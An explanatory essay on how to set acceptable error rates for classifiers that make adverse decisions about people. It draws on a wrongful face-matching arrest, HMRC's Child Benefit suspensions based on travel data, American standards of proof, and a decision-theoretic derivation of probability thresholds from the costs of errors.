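# Setting acceptable error rates for AI decisions about people

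## What errors can a classifier make about a person?

A classifier is a system that sorts cases into classes, usually by giving each case a score and comparing the score with a threshold. Police forces use classifiers to match faces, and some benefit agencies use them to choose which claims to check. Every such system makes mistakes about some people. When a mistake leads to an adverse decision, meaning one that burdens the person (a stop, an investigation, a refusal, a ban, a penalty), somebody has to decide how often that may happen. An acceptable error rate is that decision expressed as a number. Lawyers have long dealt with a version of the problem through standards of proof, the rules on how strong evidence must be before a fact counts as proven. Decision theorists have a method for setting thresholds according to how bad each kind of mistake is. Both approaches require counting the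 errors first, which can be done in several ways.

In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on a charge of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. The fullest account is the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on Dillon's behalf, so it gives only one side. According to the complaint, an officer photographed the restaurant's surveillance footage off a computer screen, and a sergeant in another agency ran the pictures through face matching software and reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The restaurant manager then picked Dillon out of a set of six photographs. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the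 day before or the day after, but the investigating officer left this out of the warrant application. Dillon spent a night in jail. The charges were dropped about two months later, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Both police agencies declined to comment to CBS.

The 93% is a similarity score. Face matching software turns each face into a string of numbers and measures how close two strings are. As the ACLU points out, writing that score as a percentage does not make it the probability that two pictures show the same person. That probability also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the right face was among them. The database that CBS News names in the case held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Searching that many faces for the closest match to a poor photograph may well turn up a lookalike, whether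 or not the real suspect is in the database. The manager's choice added less evidence than it seemed to, because the software had already picked Dillon for looking like the suspect.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier gives person x a score s(x) and flags them if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*). Some honest people have odd records and score high, while some guilty people look ordinary and score low, so no value of τ classifies everyone correctly. Raising τ flags fewer innocent people but misses more guilty ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Better data or a better model can reduce both errors at once.

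Someone has to choose the threshold τ. In live face matching, cameras scan passers-by and software compares them with a police watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that some British police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and disregard lower scores. The software would also run at 0.5 or 0.7, but officers would stop different people.

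For people near the threshold, the outcome can depend on which past cases the developers used to train the model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 simple models on different random samples of the same US data on reoffending. All 100 agreed about one person in the test set. They split roughly evenly about another, so choosing one model to use would have amounted to tossing a coin. With a more flexible type of model, nearly a quarter of the test cases were split like this. An overall error rate does not reveal the problem, because it counts how many people a model gets wrong, not whether a model trained on another sample would get different people wrong.

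### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Everyone the system screens ends up in one cell of this table.

| | Should be flagged | Should not be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the person | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| System does not flag the person | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Designers can call either class "positive". If an agency's system treated eligible claimants as the positive class, an honest claimant who lost her money would be a false negative. Meta's 2026 settlement with US states over age checks reverses the table's labels. A promise of a "false positive rate below 1%" therefore means little unless the reader knows which people the 1% refers to. When assessing burdens on people, it is simplest to let "positive" mean "flagged for an adverse decision", so that a false positive is always a person wrongly flagged.

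The usual rates differ in what they divide by:

- The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged whom the system flags anyway, FP / (FP + TN).
- The true positive rate is the share of people who should be flagged whom the system does flag, TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of flagged people whom the system flagged rightly, TP / (TP + FP).
- The base rate is the share of all screened people who have the property looked for, (TP + FN) / everyone.

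Suppose an agency screens 100,000 benefit claimants, of whom 1,000 are committing fraud, a base rate of 1%. The agency has one classifier and is choosing among three score thresholds, from the lowest in Setting A to the highest in Setting C.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 800 | 500 | 300 |
| Fraudulent claimants missed | 200 | 500 | 700 |
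| Honest claimants flagged | 990 | 99 | about 10 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Precision | 45% | 83% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Most of the people Setting A flags have done nothing wrong, even though it flags only one honest claimant in a hundred. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so the 1% of honest claimants it flags (990 people) outnumber the 80% of fraudulent claimants it flags (800 people). A caseworker who assumes that a flagged person is guilty will be wrong more often than right.

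The general formula, with t for the true positive rate, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate, is

precision = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b)).

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With Setting A's two rates unchanged, precision rises to 90% if 10% of claimants are fraudulent and falls to 7% if 0.1% are. It would be 99% in a test file where half the cases were fraudulent, so an agency can learn very little about its own claimants from a precision figure in a vendor's test. Real base rates are also hard to find. A minister's written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), puts benefit fraud at 2.2% without specifying what that is a percentage of. The official 2.0% for Child Benefit is a share of money paid out and includes honest mistakes.

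Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, hides nearly all of this. The three settings are each about 99% accurate. A system that never flags anyone would miss every fraud but classify all 99,000 honest claimants correctly, making it 99.0% accurate, higher than Setting A. Flores and colleagues show that ranking systems by accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which in criminal sentencing would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. In their automated review of 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024, accuracy was still the most common measure at two of the three.

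### The same arithmetic in a real benefit system

The example is invented but plausible. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month before that article, the department told UK Parliament that it uses no AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The test is too recent to have results.

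A better documented British case involved data matching and staff decisions rather than AI, but the same kinds of error can occur. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit, and in 2024 it had a random sample of 200,000 claimants checked against airline records to find people who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 people and judged 61% of them ineligible. Precision was therefore 61%, and roughly 1,400 people had their payments stopped wrongly, a false positive rate of about 0.7%. An official could have defended the pilot by citing the low false positive rate, even though 39% of the suspensions were wrong.

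Both figures are somewhat uncertain because they rely on HMRC's decisions about who was ineligible. HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not reply to its letter, so the 61% may include some eligible people who missed it.

When HMRC scaled up in 2025, it dropped an early check of payroll records, which in the pilot had removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost money, and used travel data going back five years instead of one. Of 23,794 suspended claims, 59% turned out to be eligible and 38% ineligible, with the rest still open, so about 14,000 claims were wrongly suspended. (The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives "over 8000", apparently leaving out 5,327 payments that HMRC restored automatically after a late payroll check.) HMRC attributes the drop in precision to its having begun to let people confirm their eligibility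 by telephone without documents. That may well have let some ineligible claimants through, but the auditors also found that dropping the payroll check brought more eligible people into the enquiries.

### Four things an "acceptable error rate" may mean

Someone who asks for an acceptable error rate may want a limit on the false positive rate. An honest person about to be screened would naturally ask for this, because they worry about being wrongly flagged. All three settings, including Setting A, meet a limit of 1%.

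A minimum precision limits the share of flagged people who are innocent, which matters to the people flagged and to whoever has to act on the list. If at least 80% of flagged claimants must be guilty, Setting A fails and Setting B passes.

A probability threshold is the lowest probability, given the evidence, at which acting against a person is allowed. It applies to each individual, whereas precision is an average over everyone flagged and can be high even when the evidence against some of them is weak. Moving from Setting C to Setting B adds 200 fraudulent claimants and 89 honest ones to the list, so the people added are on average only 69% likely to be guilty. An agency that required 80% for every individual would have to reject Setting B, even though its precision is 83%. Moving from Setting B to Setting A adds 300 fraudulent claimants and 891 honest ones, so the average likelihood of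 guilt among those added is 25%. A score can be used as this probability only if the system is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the property. The right threshold depends on how much harm each of the two errors does.

The last candidate is an error ratio, the number of false negatives the system produces for each false positive. Setting A misses one fraudulent claimant for every five honest ones it flags, Setting B misses five for every honest one it flags, and Setting C misses about 70. An error ratio is measured from the system's results, whereas a cost ratio is a judgement of how many times worse a false positive is than a false negative.

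A classifier that meets these demands can later fail some of them even if nobody changes the software. If fraud fell by half and Setting B kept its true and false positive rates, its precision would drop from 83% to about 72% and its error ratio from 5 to 2.5. An agency could therefore break a promise about precision while staying within its limit on false positives.

Even careful writers sometimes confuse these measures. The ACLU argues that if the real suspect is not in the database, every candidate the software returns is wrong, "making the false positive rate 100%". In the terms above, precision is zero, while the false positive rate, taken over millions of stored faces, would still be tiny. For the live cameras London's Metropolitan Police used in 2024–25, POST counts 2,067 true alerts out of 2,077, a precision of 99.5%, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%. Ten false alerts at that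 rate imply just over three million scans. The true positive rate cannot be calculated from these figures, because a wanted person who walked past unrecognised set off no alert.

### What a wrong flag costs

How much these numbers matter depends on what happens to the person next. When HMRC restarted its checks in March 2026, it gave people a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. An eligible parent flagged under the new procedure gets a letter, whereas the old procedure immediately stopped the whole weekly payment, which at 2026–27 rates is £27.05 for a first child and £17.90 for each further child. It would be reasonable to accept a higher false positive rate for the letter than for the suspension.

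Some of the damage can be undone. HMRC had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December, and it backdated at least some of the payments it restored. Less of the damage to Dillon can be undone. The mugshot stayed online long after the case ended, and Dillon told CBS News about now avoiding any contact with children in public.

The harm from false positives also tends to fall on people with no say over the threshold. HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants, then sent those who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation, shared among 51 people. False negatives also harm people. The harm from missed benefit fraud is spread thinly over taxpayers,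 while the harm from a missed child abductor is concentrated on a few people. Both kinds of error occurred in Dillon's case, since the police spent their effort on Dillon while the man in the footage went unidentified.

HMRC had dropped the early payroll check because it judged its temporary staff too inexperienced to do it. Its internal auditors found that nobody had properly considered how much risk HMRC was willing to take. The National Audit Office has since recommended that HMRC state how much risk it will accept in such exercises, so that staff can apply the limit consistently.

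## How sure does the law require a decision-maker to be?

Courts have long had to state how much risk of a wrong decision they will accept, as the auditors recommended that HMRC do. They state it in words, as a standard of proof, and they require stronger proof before they allow heavier burdens on people. American law has five standards that matter here.

A police officer in the United States may stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts pointing to a crime, not just a hunch. To arrest someone or get a search warrant, police need probable cause, as they did for the warrant against Robert Dillon. Neither standard requires that the suspect is probably guilty. In *Texas v. Brown* (1983), four Supreme Court justices wrote that an officer's belief need not be "more likely true than false". British police need "reasonable grounds for suspicion" to stop and search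 someone, as the philosopher Lewis Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024).

In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Americans call this standard a preponderance of the evidence, and British lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. When a civil case puts more than money at stake, American courts often require clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996) put rough numbers on these three standards and warn that the figure for clear and convincing evidence is the roughest.

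| Standard | A decision it permits | Schauer and Zeckhauser's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | None given |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search warrant | None given |
| Preponderance of the evidence | An award of damages | 51% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Indefinite commitment to a mental hospital | About 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | About 95% |

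The police standards can be low partly because a stop or an arrest is supposed to be short and open to correction. A wrongly stopped pedestrian walks on after a few minutes, and a prosecutor can drop the charge against a wrongly arrested suspect. Dillon's night in jail and the mugshot that stayed online suggest this view of arrest is too hopeful.

### Who should bear the risk of a mistake?

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a woman's pocketbook. His lawyer argued that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The family court judge agreed, but New York's statute required only a preponderance of the evidence, so the judge sent the boy to a training school that could have kept him until he was 18. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt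 of every fact that makes up a crime, for children as well as adults.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that an accused person may lose their liberty if convicted and will certainly lose their good name. He added that the public also has an interest, because people going about their ordinary lives should be confident that the government cannot convict them on doubtful evidence.

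Justice John Harlan, who agreed with the result, gave an argument that applies well outside criminal law. Judges and jurors cannot know for certain what happened, so they have to rely on beliefs that are more or less strong and sometimes wrong. Under a stricter standard, they convict fewer innocent people but acquit more guilty ones, so the choice of standard should depend on how bad each outcome is. In a suit over money, a mistake in favour of either side is about equally bad, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. Harlan thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. He cited a 1968 article by the law professor John Kaplan that applied decision theory to trials.

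Three justices dissented. Hugo Black objected that the Constitution does not mention reasonable doubt, and that judges should not replace a legislature's choice of standard with their own sense of fairness.

Nine years later, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case that fell between a money dispute and a prosecution. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He accepted that he was ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. The Court said that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. They share it about equally under a preponderance of the evidence, while society bears almost all of it in a criminal trial. The Court concluded that someone who could lose his liberty indefinitely should not have to share the risk equally with the state, so Texas needed more than a preponderance.

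The justices nevertheless did not require the criminal standard of proof. They reasoned that doctors and relatives continue to observe a committed patient and may notice if the commitment was a mistake. A seriously ill person whom the court releases is still ill, so a strict standard can harm the people it is meant to protect. They also worried that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain for a state ever to prove dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt.

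The last reason, that diagnosis is uncertain, is the weakest. Uncertain diagnosis makes wrongful commitments more common but no less harmful. The makers of a poor classifier could likewise argue for a low threshold because their system would never meet a high one. The argument was somewhat persuasive in *Addington* only because the justices also believed that many patients badly needed treatment.

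In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much proof a state needs before it permanently ends parents' rights to their child. New York required only a "fair preponderance" of the evidence, which the Court observed was no more certainty than the state required to award damages. Five justices held that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence and allowed states to require more. They reasoned that wrongly preserving the parents' rights would probably leave the child in an unsettled situation, while wrongly ending them would destroy a family unnecessarily. The four dissenters also weighed the harms of each mistake, but they thought the child's interest in a stable home mattered about as much as the parents' interest, so neither side should bear more of the risk of error.

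### The test for administrative decisions

*Santosky* took its framework from a case about a benefit agency. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after reviewing his file, without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
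- what the safeguard would cost the government in money and administrative work

It held that the agency could stop payments first and hold the full hearing later, partly because a claimant who won would receive the missed payments.

The test concerns procedures and sets no number, but its second factor is an error rate, which the Court found hard to measure. The parties' figures for how often reviewers had overturned decisions ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants had appealed. The Court also said that the risk of error in typical cases should shape the rules, not the risk in rare exceptions. An agency would have to judge a classifier in the same way.

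American constitutional law does not bind HMRC, but the three factors fit its Child Benefit checks well. Families stood to lose a weekly payment, most of the 2025 suspensions were wrong, and the payroll check that could have prevented some of them would mainly have taken up experienced staff's time. On those facts, HMRC would have struggled to defend suspending payments before making enquiries.

### Blackstone's ten and its rivals

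Harlan did not say how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, but other lawyers have suggested ratios. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better "that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, had preferred five. John Fortescue, in the fifteenth century, said twenty, and Thomas Starkie, in a nineteenth-century treatise on evidence, said ninety-nine. Read as judgements of relative harm, these ratios imply that a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is at least about 83% (Hale), 91% (Blackstone), 95% (Fortescue) or 99% (Starkie).

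Blackstone's ten to one is a cost ratio, which compares the harm of convicting an innocent person with the harm of acquitting a guilty one. He was not predicting the error ratio, which is the number of guilty people courts acquit for every innocent person they convict. The error ratio also depends on whom prosecutors charge. If they charged only guilty people, even the most careless court would never convict an innocent one.

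The phrase "reasonable doubt" may have started as a relaxation of the rules for convicting someone. According to *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019), early English jurors believed they risked damnation if they convicted an innocent person, and so acquitted on almost any doubt. By the late eighteenth century, courts had begun to tell jurors that only reasonable doubts counted. Historians still argue about how much religion contributed to this change.

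### What judges and jurors take the words to mean

Judges do not agree on what probability the phrase stands for. Pi and colleagues report a survey, published in 1982, in which judges gave reasonable doubt an average of about 90%. They list 127 individual answers:

| Probability of guilt required | Number of judges |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 56 |
| 92%, 93%, 94% or 97% | 4 (one each) |
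| 95% | 31 |
| 100% | 21 |

If the 21 judges at the bottom of the table meant their answer literally, they could never convict anyone, because no real evidence could satisfy it. Mock jurors' answers vary even more, from below 50% to 100%, and the averages differ widely between studies. Pi and colleagues conclude that two defendants who face essentially the same evidence can get different verdicts merely because their juries understand the phrase differently.

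There is less evidence about the other standards. Judge Jack Weinstein polled colleagues in one New York federal district for *United States v. Fatico* (1978). Nearly all put a preponderance at just over 50%. Those who gave figures for clear and convincing evidence ranged from 60% to 75%, and for reasonable doubt from 76% to 95%. Only about ten judges took part, too few to represent judges in general, but even among them one judge's figure for clear and convincing evidence nearly reached another's for reasonable doubt. In *Addington* the Supreme Court admitted that nobody had directly studied how jurors understand the three standards, and guessed that they find the middle one hardest to understand.

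Jurors seem to respond to numerical standards of proof. In mock trials that Pi and colleagues cite, people given the same facts convicted more often under an 80% threshold than under a 90% threshold. Changing the wording of a verbal standard made comparatively little difference.

Courts still refuse to give juries a number for reasonable doubt, and many refuse to define the term at all. Some appeal judges believe that definitions confuse jurors, and others that they tend to help the prosecution. In 1887 an Indiana court upheld a trial judge's refusal to read Blackstone's maxim to the jury. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Wigmore, who pointed out that nobody has found a way to measure how strongly a person believes something. Without such a measure, a juror told to be 95% sure cannot check whether they are.

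Public trust may be another obstacle to an official figure. Brennan warned in *Winship* against a standard that leaves people in doubt about whether courts are condemning the innocent. If the figure were 95%, the public would know that courts will convict someone who has a one-in-twenty chance of being innocent. "Beyond reasonable doubt" may permit the same risk without making it explicit.

Pi and colleagues think the courts are inconsistent, because a judge who endorses ten to one has already implied a numerical threshold. They also argue that jurors' trouble with percentages doesn't have to rule out using one. If jurors reliably applied a threshold nine-tenths as high as the one in their instructions, a judge who wanted 80% could tell them to use 89%. That would work only if the bias were stable and somebody had measured it.

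Whether or not juries should be given a number, a classifier's designers cannot leave the standard as "reasonable doubt", as courts do. Software needs a numerical threshold to compare with a score, so somebody has to choose one.

### Adverse decisions outside the criminal courts

A serious accusation does not need criminal-level proof in every setting, though people often assume it does. Schauer and Zeckhauser describe a Vermont police officer who stood trial for sexually harassing an employee of the department. The jury heard one complainant, but the court excluded four more witnesses with similar testimony. After the acquittal, the department simply reinstated the officer. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the department relied on a verdict that answered a different question. The jury had to decide whether the state could punish someone for particular acts, while the department had to decide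 whether to keep employing a person who might have a pattern of harassment.

On their account, the criminal standard is strict because of what conviction does to people, not because of the kind of act in question. When imprisonment is not at stake, the balance of harms changes and sometimes reverses. Suppose a school has several applicants for a teaching job and estimates a 6% chance that one of them sexually harasses students. A jury that needs 95% certainty must acquit if there is a 6% chance of innocence. If the harm of hiring a harasser outweighs the harm of rejecting a good teacher by the same ratio as the harm of convicting an innocent person outweighs that of acquitting a guilty one, then by the same reasoning a 6% chance of guilt is enough to reject the applicant.

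The school could reasonably turn down the job applicant at 6% because it has other candidates and can reject this one privately without giving a reason. Even so, Schauer and Zeckhauser say that it should ideally investigate further before acting on so little evidence. If the school announced its suspicion, it would need stronger evidence, because the stigma would follow the applicant to other jobs. It would also need stronger evidence to dismiss a serving teacher, and they use 35% as an illustration. Before expelling a pupil for cheating, the school could reasonably want something close to criminal proof, because a missed cheat may mean one undeserved grade, while a finding of dishonesty could damage the pupil's prospects for years.

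Schauer and Zeckhauser would similarly ask for more evidence to fire someone than to refuse to hire them. Employees have arranged their lives around the job, and time without a complaint counts somewhat in their favour. An employer who keeps a suspected employee can still dismiss them later, but can seldom rehire someone after a mistaken dismissal. Their tolerance of weak evidence in hiring assumes that a rejected applicant can find work elsewhere. That assumption looks weaker if many employers use the same screening software. One mistaken score could then lead many firms to reject the same applicant, and those private refusals could together do as much damage as a public accusation.

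Schauer and Zeckhauser's reasoning suggests that an online platform should have several probability thresholds, although they did not discuss platforms. A fairly low probability that a user is a child could justify asking for proof of age, because the request is a small burden and a missed child may come to harm. Closing an account that someone has used for ten years is more like dismissal, since the user may lose photographs, contacts or a source of income. If the platform also reports the user to the police for suspected child abuse, the potential harm is close to that of a criminal charge.

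Schauer and Zeckhauser also consider repeated accusations. Suppose that 2% of employees are harassers and that in any given period a harasser is ten times as likely as anyone else to attract a complaint. After a complaint in one period, the probability that the employee is a harasser is 17%. After complaints in three periods, it is 95%. An organisation that considers each complaint separately, and drops each one because 17% is too low, will keep someone who is almost certainly a harasser. They propose that a designated official keep a confidential record of complaints that are possibly true, and pass the file on once the combined evidence is strong enough.

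Platforms that count "strikes" against a user do something similar. But the calculation assumes that an innocent person who has received one complaint is no more likely to receive another. That may be true when the complainants have never heard of one another, but it is unlikely to be true of repeated flags from one classifier, because a model that misreads a user's dialect once will probably misread it again. In the extreme case, three flags provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 17%.

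Schauer and Zeckhauser also suggest a higher standard of proof when the doubt is about whether the suspect is the right person. People accept weak evidence of a serious wrong more readily when they are fairly sure that the suspect did something wrong. If an applicant is judged 6% likely to be a harasser because they touched students unusually often, even the innocent explanation for the touching may be troubling. Someone whom the police have mistaken for another person, as Dillon says happened to him, has done nothing wrong.

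### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

Schauer and Zeckhauser would let the standard of proof differ between a court and an employer. Ross asks whether it should also differ between criminal cases. At present the standard is worded the same way for war crimes and petty theft. British civil courts also use a single standard, the balance of probabilities, to decide both whether a garden hedge is overgrown and whether the state may take an endangered child from its home.

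Ross considers two arguments for a single standard of proof and finds neither decisive. The first is that a single standard seems to treat everyone equally before the law. But some countries give juries only to defendants facing serious charges, and few people think this makes the other trials unfair. The second is that it protects public confidence, since people might regard convictions under a lower standard as second-class. But the public does not seem to look down on civil judgments because they require less proof.

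The argument for varying the standard is that some errors are worse than others. Many people would let ten murderers go free to avoid executing one innocent person, but far fewer would do so to avoid wrongly fining someone £100 for stealing a chocolate bar. Offenders also differ in how likely they are to offend again and how much harm they would do. The philosopher Larry Laudan relied on reoffending to argue that the criminal standard is too high, and at one point suggested about 65%. Critics have disputed his statistics, but Ross's objection would apply even if the statistics were right: if murderers reoffended often enough and long sentences prevented enough murders, this reasoning would require courts to convict for murder on weaker evidence than for petty theft.

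Ross himself proposes that the standard of proof should rise with the severity of the punishment, but should not fall because a suspect would be dangerous if released. Under this proposal, judges should require stronger proof of theft in a country that cuts off thieves' hands than in one that fines them. For Ross, a court that convicts someone signals that the community may blame and punish that person. An acquittal means only that the evidence was too weak to blame the defendant for this crime, not that the defendant is safe.

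This leaves out the harm of wrongful acquittals, which Harlan thought had to be weighed. Ross can leave it out because criminal courts assign blame. Ross accepts that in an epidemic of a deadly disease, the state might be justified in quarantining someone with only a 50% chance of being infected, because quarantine manages a risk and does not condemn anyone.

The distinction is also useful for administrative decisions. An agency that asks a parent to confirm where they live is not accusing them of anything, so it may weigh unnecessary letters against missed overpayments. A finding of fraud is an accusation, and on Ross's reasoning an agency cannot justify making one on weaker evidence by pointing to the amount of fraud that goes undetected. Suspensions and bans are harder to classify because officials may describe them as precautions, while the people concerned are likely to experience them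 as punishments.

Juries may already adjust the standard of proof to the severity of the penalty, since the standard's wording leaves room for interpretation. Conviction rates in England rose after the country stopped transporting and executing offenders for many crimes, as one would expect if jurors had wanted more proof when the penalty was harsher. Ross points out that jurors may instead have been refusing to enforce penalties they thought unjust, however strong the evidence.

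The stakes also vary from person to person. A long sentence may do more harm to a defendant with young children than to one without. No court could work out a separate standard of proof for every defendant by hand, but Ross notes that algorithms might make this possible and leaves open whether it would be desirable. The equality objection would be much stronger against individual standards. Two people facing the same charge on the same evidence could get different verdicts because a model predicted that one would suffer more in prison.

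### From a judged case to a threshold

The reasoning in *Winship* and *Addington* applies to classifiers with little change. Whoever sets a threshold divides the risk of error between the people the system may flag and everyone else. The right division depends on what each side stands to lose and how easy it is to correct a mistake.

It also makes sense for an agency to reserve heavier measures for stronger evidence, as the law does. In the invented benefit example, the claimants Setting B added were on average 69% likely to be committing fraud, which is enough for a preponderance of the evidence but not for clear and convincing evidence if that means 75%. Those flagged only by Setting A were on average 25% likely to be committing fraud, so the agency might fairly send them questions but would have a poor case for stopping their benefits.

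Judges and jurors, however, apply a standard of proof at the end of a case, after both sides have had a chance to present evidence, and a flagged person has not had a trial. A classifier scores people using whatever data its designers chose, which rarely includes the person's own explanation. HMRC needed a parent's reply, or the payroll, to correct what its travel records suggested. A high score is therefore closer to an accusation than to a verdict, even if the probability attached to it would satisfy a court.

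A court also applies its standard to one defendant at a time, and the next jury may understand it differently, whereas a threshold settles in advance how the system will treat everyone it screens. A juror who is 95% sure can sincerely believe that the defendant is guilty, but an official who approves action against 10,000 people, each 95% likely to be guilty, should expect about 500 to be innocent.

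## How do the costs of errors fix a decision threshold?

Whether 500 mistaken actions in 10,000 are too many depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with a miss. If it is ten times as bad, the 500 mistakes are as bad as 5,000 misses. Acting prevented 9,500 misses, so the official was right to act. If it is 20 times as bad, the mistakes are as bad as 10,000 misses, and the official should have left everyone alone. The two choices are equally good when a wrong action is 19 times as bad as a miss. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, turns this calculation into a general rule.

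### Deriving the rule

Suppose the evidence gives a probability p that a person is guilty. If an agency acts, the result is a true positive with probability p and a false positive with probability 1 − p. If it does nothing, the result is a false negative with probability p and a true negative with probability 1 − p. Let U stand for the value, or utility, of each result, which may be negative. The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

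- Acting: p·U_TP + (1 − p)·U_FP
- Not acting: p·U_FN + (1 − p)·U_TN

Acting is at least as good as not acting when

p·(U_TP − U_FN) ≥ (1 − p)·(U_TN − U_FP).

The bracket on the left is the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to leave a guilty person alone than to act against them. The bracket on the right is the cost of a wrong flag, meaning how much worse it is to act against an innocent person than to leave them alone. Solving for p gives the probability threshold:

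p* = (U_TN − U_FP) / [(U_TP − U_FN) + (U_TN − U_FP)].

If r is the cost ratio (the cost of a wrong flag divided by the cost of a miss), this simplifies to p* = r / (1 + r). As Cooper and colleagues note, only the relative costs matter, so doubling both does not change the threshold.

The American lawyers John Kaplan and Alan Cullison independently applied this reasoning to trials in the late 1960s, according to Jellema (2025) in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*. Kaplan, whom Justice Harlan cited in *Winship*, counted only the harm done by errors. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a probability of guilt of 10/11, or 91%. Pi and colleagues define reasonable doubt as the standard that minimises the expected social cost of both errors.

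People who build classifiers use the same rule. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (Berk, Bleich and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that estimates the probability that a released defendant will be arrested for a felony. If failing to predict an arrest is twice as bad as wrongly predicting one, the model should predict an arrest at any probability above 33%. If wrongly predicting an arrest is three times as bad as failing to predict one, the threshold is 75%. Many analysts leave the threshold at 50%, which treats the two errors as equally bad, whether or not anyone intended to.

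The formula applies only when both costs are positive. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, follows Kaplan in describing jurors for whom one cost is not positive. A juror might think it is better to convict even an innocent defendant, and so convict whatever the evidence. Another might think the penalty is too harsh even for the guilty, and so always acquit.

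### What correct decisions are worth

Leaving out the value of correct verdicts can greatly change the result of the calculation. Kaplan left it out for convenience and, according to *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification* (Cullerne Bown, 2018), thought the omission made no real difference. Laurence Tribe, a law professor who opposed bringing mathematics into trials, argued in 1971 that the calculation needs all four outcomes.

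Erik Lillquist, another law professor, proposed a set of values in 2002 that Jellema uses as an illustration. Acquitting an innocent person is worth 0, convicting a guilty person 1, acquitting a guilty person −1 and convicting an innocent person −10. The formula gives

p* = (0 + 10) / [(1 + 1) + (0 + 10)] = 10/12, or 83%.

A false conviction is still ten times as bad as a false acquittal, yet the threshold has dropped from 91% to 83%. Convicting a guilty person now avoids a loss of 1 and gains a benefit of 1, so a false acquittal costs 2 relative to a correct conviction, and the true cost ratio is 10 to 2, or five.

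The figure of ten in Lillquist's list has no meaning by itself, because utilities have no natural zero. DeKay compares them to temperatures. 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. If Lillquist had subtracted 10 from all four values, a false acquittal would be −11 and a false conviction −20, which is less than twice as bad. The threshold would still be 83%, because the differences in the formula would be the same. People who say that one error is "ten times worse" than another therefore need to say what they are comparing each error with. The sensible comparison is with the correct decision about the same person, which is the comparison the cost ratio r uses.

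Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, collected published proposals that all make a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal but value correct verdicts differently. According to Jellema, the resulting thresholds range from 55% to 95%. For example, someone who values convicting a guilty person at 7 and otherwise agrees with Lillquist gets 10/18, or 56%. Someone who puts no value on convicting the guilty but values acquitting an innocent person at 10 gets 20/21, or 95%. Laudan and Saunders conclude that there is no theoretical basis for the common belief that every plausible set of values leads to a very high standard of proof. They also think some plausible values would put it below 50%.

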